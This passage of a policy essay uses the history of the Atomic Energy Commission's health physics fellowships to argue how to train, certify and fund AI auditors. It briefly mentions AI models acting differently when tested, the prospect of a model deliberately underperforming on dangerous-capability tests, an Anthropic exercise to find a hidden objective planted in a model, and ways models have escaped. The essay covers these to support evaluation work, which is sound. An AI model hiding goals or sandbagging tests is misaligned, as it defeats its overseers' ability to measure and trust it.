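A health physicist in 1950 had the roentgen, a meter to measure it with and a permissible dose to compare the reading against. AI evaluators' measurements and thresholds are much less settled. Even METR's careful estimate for GPT-5 was very uncertain, and Illinois lets each developer set its own danger threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, and often don't make clear what counts as a pass.

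Even with a unit, measurements could be inconsistent. In 1954 Marshall Brucer, who ran the Oak Ridge Institute's medical division, set out to check how well clinics measured radioactive iodine in the thyroid. His staff bought shop mannequins, fitted their necks with artificial thyroids containing a known amount of radioactivity, and shipped them from one laboratory to the next. ORAU says the results were extremely far from the known values.

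P. R. Bell and J. E. Francis of the Oak Ridge laboratory worked out why. The clinics' detectors were counting rays that had scattered inside the body and lost energy, as well as rays that came straight from the gland. They built an instrument that counted only rays within a narrow band of energy, and its readings agreed well with the known values.

AI evaluators can run a similar check by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. One trial with four teams is too small to measure how reliable evaluators are, but regular trials could show which methods fail and why.

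Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would take less work because nobody has to prepare a model, but five auditors can agree and all be wrong. To check whether their measurements were accurate, the clinics needed a mannequin with a known dose in its neck.

Even with better instruments, an AI model may behave differently when it is tested, whereas cobalt-60 emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, and a future model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator who gets a reassuring result therefore has to ask whether the model was trying, a question that health physicists did not face with their equipment.

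### What would 40 fellows a year provide?

The Atomic Energy Commission never said how many health physics jobs were vacant, but it could be fairly sure that its contractors would have jobs for the people it trained, because it knew how much it was building. Its *Major Activities in Atomic Energy Programs, July-December 1951* reports that atomic plants accounted for 3% of the country's building expenditure in those six months and employed nearly 2% of its construction workers.

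Counts of AI evaluators depend heavily on the definition. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the most advanced AI. The British government's count of people in AI assurance is dozens of times larger. However, *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) notes that only 84 of the 524 firms in that count specialised in assurance. The paper also cites a 2022 survey of the field in which 37% of self-described practitioners had taken part in an audit.

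A sponsor would need at least a rough count of jobs, by type of work, before deciding how many people to train. Physics Today found that even the size of the radiation workforce is still hard to determine, partly because its members belong to so many different fields.

Suppose that a new programme took 40 fellows a year, roughly the commission's average, and had the same 82% retention:

40 × 0.82 ≈ 33 practitioners a year

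The next table compares this with the number of openings. Its figures are based on guesses that "a few hundred" evaluators means 300 and that 15% of people leave their posts each year.

| Posts | Number | Openings a year from turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, low estimate | 20 | 3 |
| Illinois audits, high estimate | 60 | 9 |
| Evaluators at non-profits and government institutes today | 300 | 45 |
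| Three times as many | 900 | 135 |

Two classes of fellows could fill every specialist post that the Illinois law is likely to create, and later classes would produce several graduates for each opening. But the same programme would train too few people to replace those leaving today's non-profits and institutes. The programme's right size depends much more on whether other governments require audits than on the Illinois law.

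The figure of 33 is also optimistic. At the lower rate of 61%, which leaves out former fellows who were still studying, it would be 24. AI developers would also hire some of the 33. If they hired 40%, about the share of Anthropic's first fellows who joined that company, 20 would be left for independent work. Some of those 20 would have become evaluators without a fellowship.

To estimate the cost, start with the $4,400 that the commission spent on each fellowship year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) puts American consumer prices at 337.511 in October 2026, on a scale where the average for 1982–84 is 100. An inflation calculator, *$86 in 1960 is worth $970.17 today*, gives the average for 1960 as 29.6. So the equivalent today is:

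$4,400 × 337.511 ÷ 29.6 ≈ $50,200

The base year is 1960, near the middle of the programme, because the $4,400 is an average over more than 20 years. A base year of 1950 would give about $62,000, and 1972 about $36,000. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index* page describes the data as generally comparable back to 1913, so the choice of year probably matters more than changes in how officials measure prices.

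AI fellows would probably cost more than the commission's did, even after adjusting for inflation, because stipends in AI are already higher. The table assumes that fellows study for about a year and a half on average, as the commission's did, so admitting 40 a year means funding about 61 fellowship years. The last two rows add $50,000 a year for tuition, computing and supervision, which is also a guess.

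| Basis for the cost | One fellowship year | Whole programme, per year | Each practitioner retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's average, in October 2026 dollars | $50,200 | $3 million | $93,000 |
| Stipend at the MATS rate, plus $50,000 | $115,000 | $7 million | $210,000 |
| Stipend at Anthropic's rate, plus $50,000 | $250,000 | $15 million | $460,000 |

Even the most expensive version would cost roughly a fifth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, which Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million a year.

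Jobs would cost much more than training. If a government created a post for each of the 33 graduates at $200,000 a year, including overheads, it would spend $6.6 million in the first year and $33 million by the fifth. The commission never had to weigh the two costs against each other, because it needed the workers anyway.

A government that did not want to employ evaluators itself could create jobs for them by requiring audits, as Illinois has. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. One of these steps should come before a large fellowship programme, because the commission's former fellows tended to stay in the line of work they first entered, and an AI fellow who finishes without an offer from an independent evaluator can easily find a better-paid job with a developer.

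### What should the syllabus contain?

Much of what Rochester taught its first fellows is still true, but today's AI tests could be obsolete before a fellow graduates. AI evaluators also have not agreed on a set of methods that a course could teach. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, found more than 28 auditing approaches, aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification.

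The skills these methods rely on change more slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose that every accredited auditor learn about AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and then specialise in a field such as biosecurity or information security. The table shows one way to divide a syllabus into parts that should last for years and parts that teachers would have to update for each class.

| Subject | What should last | What to update |
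|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Sampling and error | Scoring software |
| Test design | Whether a test measures what it claims to | Current sets of tasks |
| Elicitation | How poor tools can hide an ability | The best tools and prompts |
| Computer security | How to isolate a system | Ways that models have escaped |
| Threats | How an attack works, stage by stage | Which stages models can help with |
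| Auditing | Evidence, records and independence | Laws and contracts |

For an example of something that should last, suppose that a model gets through 100 safety tests without a failure. If it actually failed 3% of the time, the chance of such a clean run would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A run of 100 tests without a failure is weak evidence against a failure rate of 2% or even 3%. A 3% rate would mean 30,000 failures daily at a million requests a day. Evaluators need to know this whichever model is on the market, just as health physicists need to know when a radiation measurement calls for a longer count.

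The commission's fellowship board first let Rochester and Vanderbilt teach to their strengths, and set the required courses later. That approach would suit AI even better, though a board for AI evaluators could require statistics, test design and security from the start and let universities experiment with the rest.

AI systems may also take over part of the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so that audits are consistent and can be repeated when a model changes. If AI could do half the work of an audit, the low estimate for Illinois would fall from 20 people to 10. Demand might not fall that far, because regulators could ask for more audits if each one cost less.

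Automation also requires evaluators to check the AI tools they use, which is especially awkward if a tool comes from the developer under audit. AI seems more likely to replace routine measurement, the equivalent of carrying instruments around Hanford, than the work of designing methods, so a fellowship should spend most of its time on choosing tests and interpreting results.

### Could fellows train inside AI developers?

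To train inside a developer, an AI fellow would need the company's permission or a legal right to enter.

Even experienced evaluators have had trouble getting enough access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often only days. Developers sometimes limited how many requests evaluators could send, or changed a model partway through testing, which made earlier results useless. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 offer more access, but only to four organisations.

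*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that regulations should give auditors the power to obtain proprietary information. Illinois will give this power to the auditors that developers hire. A trainee on an auditor's staff could presumably see much of the same material. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about trainees to the law.

Fellows could also train with independent evaluators. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, and Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. If every ten staff could supervise one fellow, these three organisations could take 13 to 17 fellows at a time. The commission's fellows all came in the same summer, but a class of 40 would have to be spread over the year. If the organisations took a new group every three months, they could train 52 to 68 fellows a year.

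Most of those places would be in Britain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has far fewer resources than the UK institute, so an American programme would have to enlarge the centre or persuade developers to take fellows. Government laboratories could also require security clearances, which would exclude many foreign students in American computer science departments.

Fellows can learn a good deal without entering a developer's offices. Anyone can download some capable models and examine their internal workings, whereas a physics student in 1950 could work with a reactor only at its site. Fellows could practise auditing by searching an imaginary company's records for a false safety claim planted by their teachers. Neither exercise would teach them how to question a developer's staff or handle a disagreement over access. Those skills seem the best reasons to require field training.

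### Who should choose the fellows, and who should test them?

An AI fellowship programme could easily copy the commission's use of practitioners to select fellows. Most members of the commission's fellowship board either worked in health physics or taught it. An AI board would need people who had run evaluations themselves, and their experience would be worth checking because many self-described practitioners have never taken part in an audit.

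The main difficulty is that many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be training people to judge. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. A fellowship board could similarly choose a chair with no shares in any developer and publish the other members' holdings. Barring all shareholders from the board might leave too few qualified people.

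Follow-up surveys would be just as easy to organise. ORAU's 2006 review covers studies of former trainees from 1953 to 2003, so one organisation can run such surveys for decades. For AI, a single retention rate would be misleading, because a programme could report 82% even if everyone it counted worked for developers. The survey should record who pays each former fellow, whether they still evaluate models and whether they can publish what they find. It should collect the same information from the alternates who narrowly missed a fellowship.

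An examination for AI evaluators could wait a few years. Health physicists waited more than a decade after the first fellowships for theirs, and by then the examiners had plenty of experienced colleagues to base a standard on. An AI examination also needs questions with known answers. Examiners could plant faults in a model and give each candidate two days to find them, much as Brucer's staff used the mannequins to test clinics. They would need new models for every sitting, and a certificate should probably expire after two or three years.

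An AI certificate would matter more if regulators took account of it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reports that outside auditors in American aviation must complete training in a specific quality standard. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its guidance on choosing and training power plant staff, the American Board of Health Physics welcomed the revision as a complement to its own programme. Illinois could similarly accept a good certificate as part of a firm's "demonstrated competence". Requiring a certificate before a good one exists would mostly benefit the first organisation to sell one.

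### Train, convert or wait?

Governments could respond to the shortage of evaluators by training a new profession, retraining people from machine learning and computer security, or waiting until the science is better.

Advocates of a new auditing profession worry that audits will become a box-ticking exercise if auditors lack skill or depend on developers. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels, and extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Many academics already have the technical skills and could use the income. They argue that without academics it may be hard to find enough disinterested auditors quickly.

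The argument for conversion is that most of the necessary skills already exist in other occupations. A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, knows how to contain a dangerous program. Brundage and colleagues also support conversion, at least for the near future. They suggest that large professional firms work with specialist subcontractors, while one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit.

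Oak Ridge is another precedent, besides Du Pont's pharmacist. ORAU reports that short courses in using radioactive isotopes, run by the Institute's medical division, qualified physicians for a commission licence, and that several of them later became leaders in nuclear medicine. The physicians already knew how to treat patients and only had to learn about radiation.

Conversion is also quicker and cheaper. A year-long class starting in September 2027 would finish about eight months after the Illinois requirement begins. A three-month course would cost about $27,500 per person, including the MATS stipend and a quarter of the $50,000 allowance for other costs. The $7 million for a year of fellowships could instead put about 250 people through the course. If at least one in seven became an evaluator, the course would produce more evaluators than the fellowships.

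This comparison slightly overstates the case for conversion, because it assumes there are 250 suitable applicants and enough people to teach them. Three months is also too short to learn everything in the syllabus above. People who come from developers may want to go back, since developers pay much better.

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows what a competent evaluator should do. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* provides some of the best evidence for a delay, though it does not call for one. More than half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role, and about two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals. A certificate based on such immature methods could give the public false confidence.

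Health physicists trained people before their own science was mature, with mixed results. The wartime school at Oak Ridge provided the staff that Hanford needed. The staff at first missed the danger of iodine in milk, but without them nobody at Hanford would have been measuring the iodine.

It therefore makes more sense to delay the examination than the training. Short conversion courses look like the best way to prepare for 2028. A fellowship programme could start alongside them with perhaps 10 or 15 people a year, and grow if other governments require audits. Its fellows should spend much of their time on problems that a short course cannot cover, above all how to tell whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Any progress they made would improve the training of other evaluators.

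### Who should pay?

The commission paid for health physicists' training and, through its contractors, for most of their salaries. An AI programme could fund training separately from salaries, but training paid for by a neutral source would do little for fellows' independence if a developer then paid their salaries.

Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to pay auditors but do not recommend one yet, because there is little evidence about which works best. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. The table compares the main options, and most of the weaknesses it lists are inferences.

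| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under audit | Simple, and already common | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Government, from its budget | Developers have no direct control | A government keen on AI could cut the money |
| All developers, through a levy | No developer pays its own auditor | Developers may lobby over how the fund works |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore losses beyond what they cover |
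| Business customers | They want products that work | They may care little about harm to others |
| Philanthropists | Independent of developers and government | A few donors could shape the whole field |

Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits of ordinary accidents, but a weaker one for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Brundage and colleagues also think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the unknown risks of developing it.

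A levy looks more promising. Suppose ten developers fall under the Illinois law and each has the minimum revenue of $500 million, for a total of $5 billion. A levy of 0.14% would raise the $7 million for fellowships, and 1.2% would raise $60 million, enough to pay 300 evaluators $200,000 each. The largest developers earn far more than the minimum, so the rates could be much lower.

A levy would also make auditors less dependent on individual developers, because their fees would come from a common fund. This dependence is hard to avoid while developers pay auditors directly. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients needs at least seven to stay within 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. If only ten developers need audits, a firm that does no other work would have to audit all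 of them to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

The fund should also choose the auditors, or developers could still favour friendly ones. It could appoint each auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years, during which the developer could not dismiss them. Auditors should not sell advice to a developer they audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* calls this a serious conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

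The sponsor of the AI fellowships could give an independent organisation several years of funding at once and let it choose the board. The commission kept more control over its nuclear engineering fellowships. ORAU records that the commission had to approve every board nominee and that members served staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms would help keep an AI board up to date.

If there is too little money to fund both, independent jobs should come before independent fellowships. For the experts who studied the uranium mines, who employed them seems to have mattered more than the source of their training.
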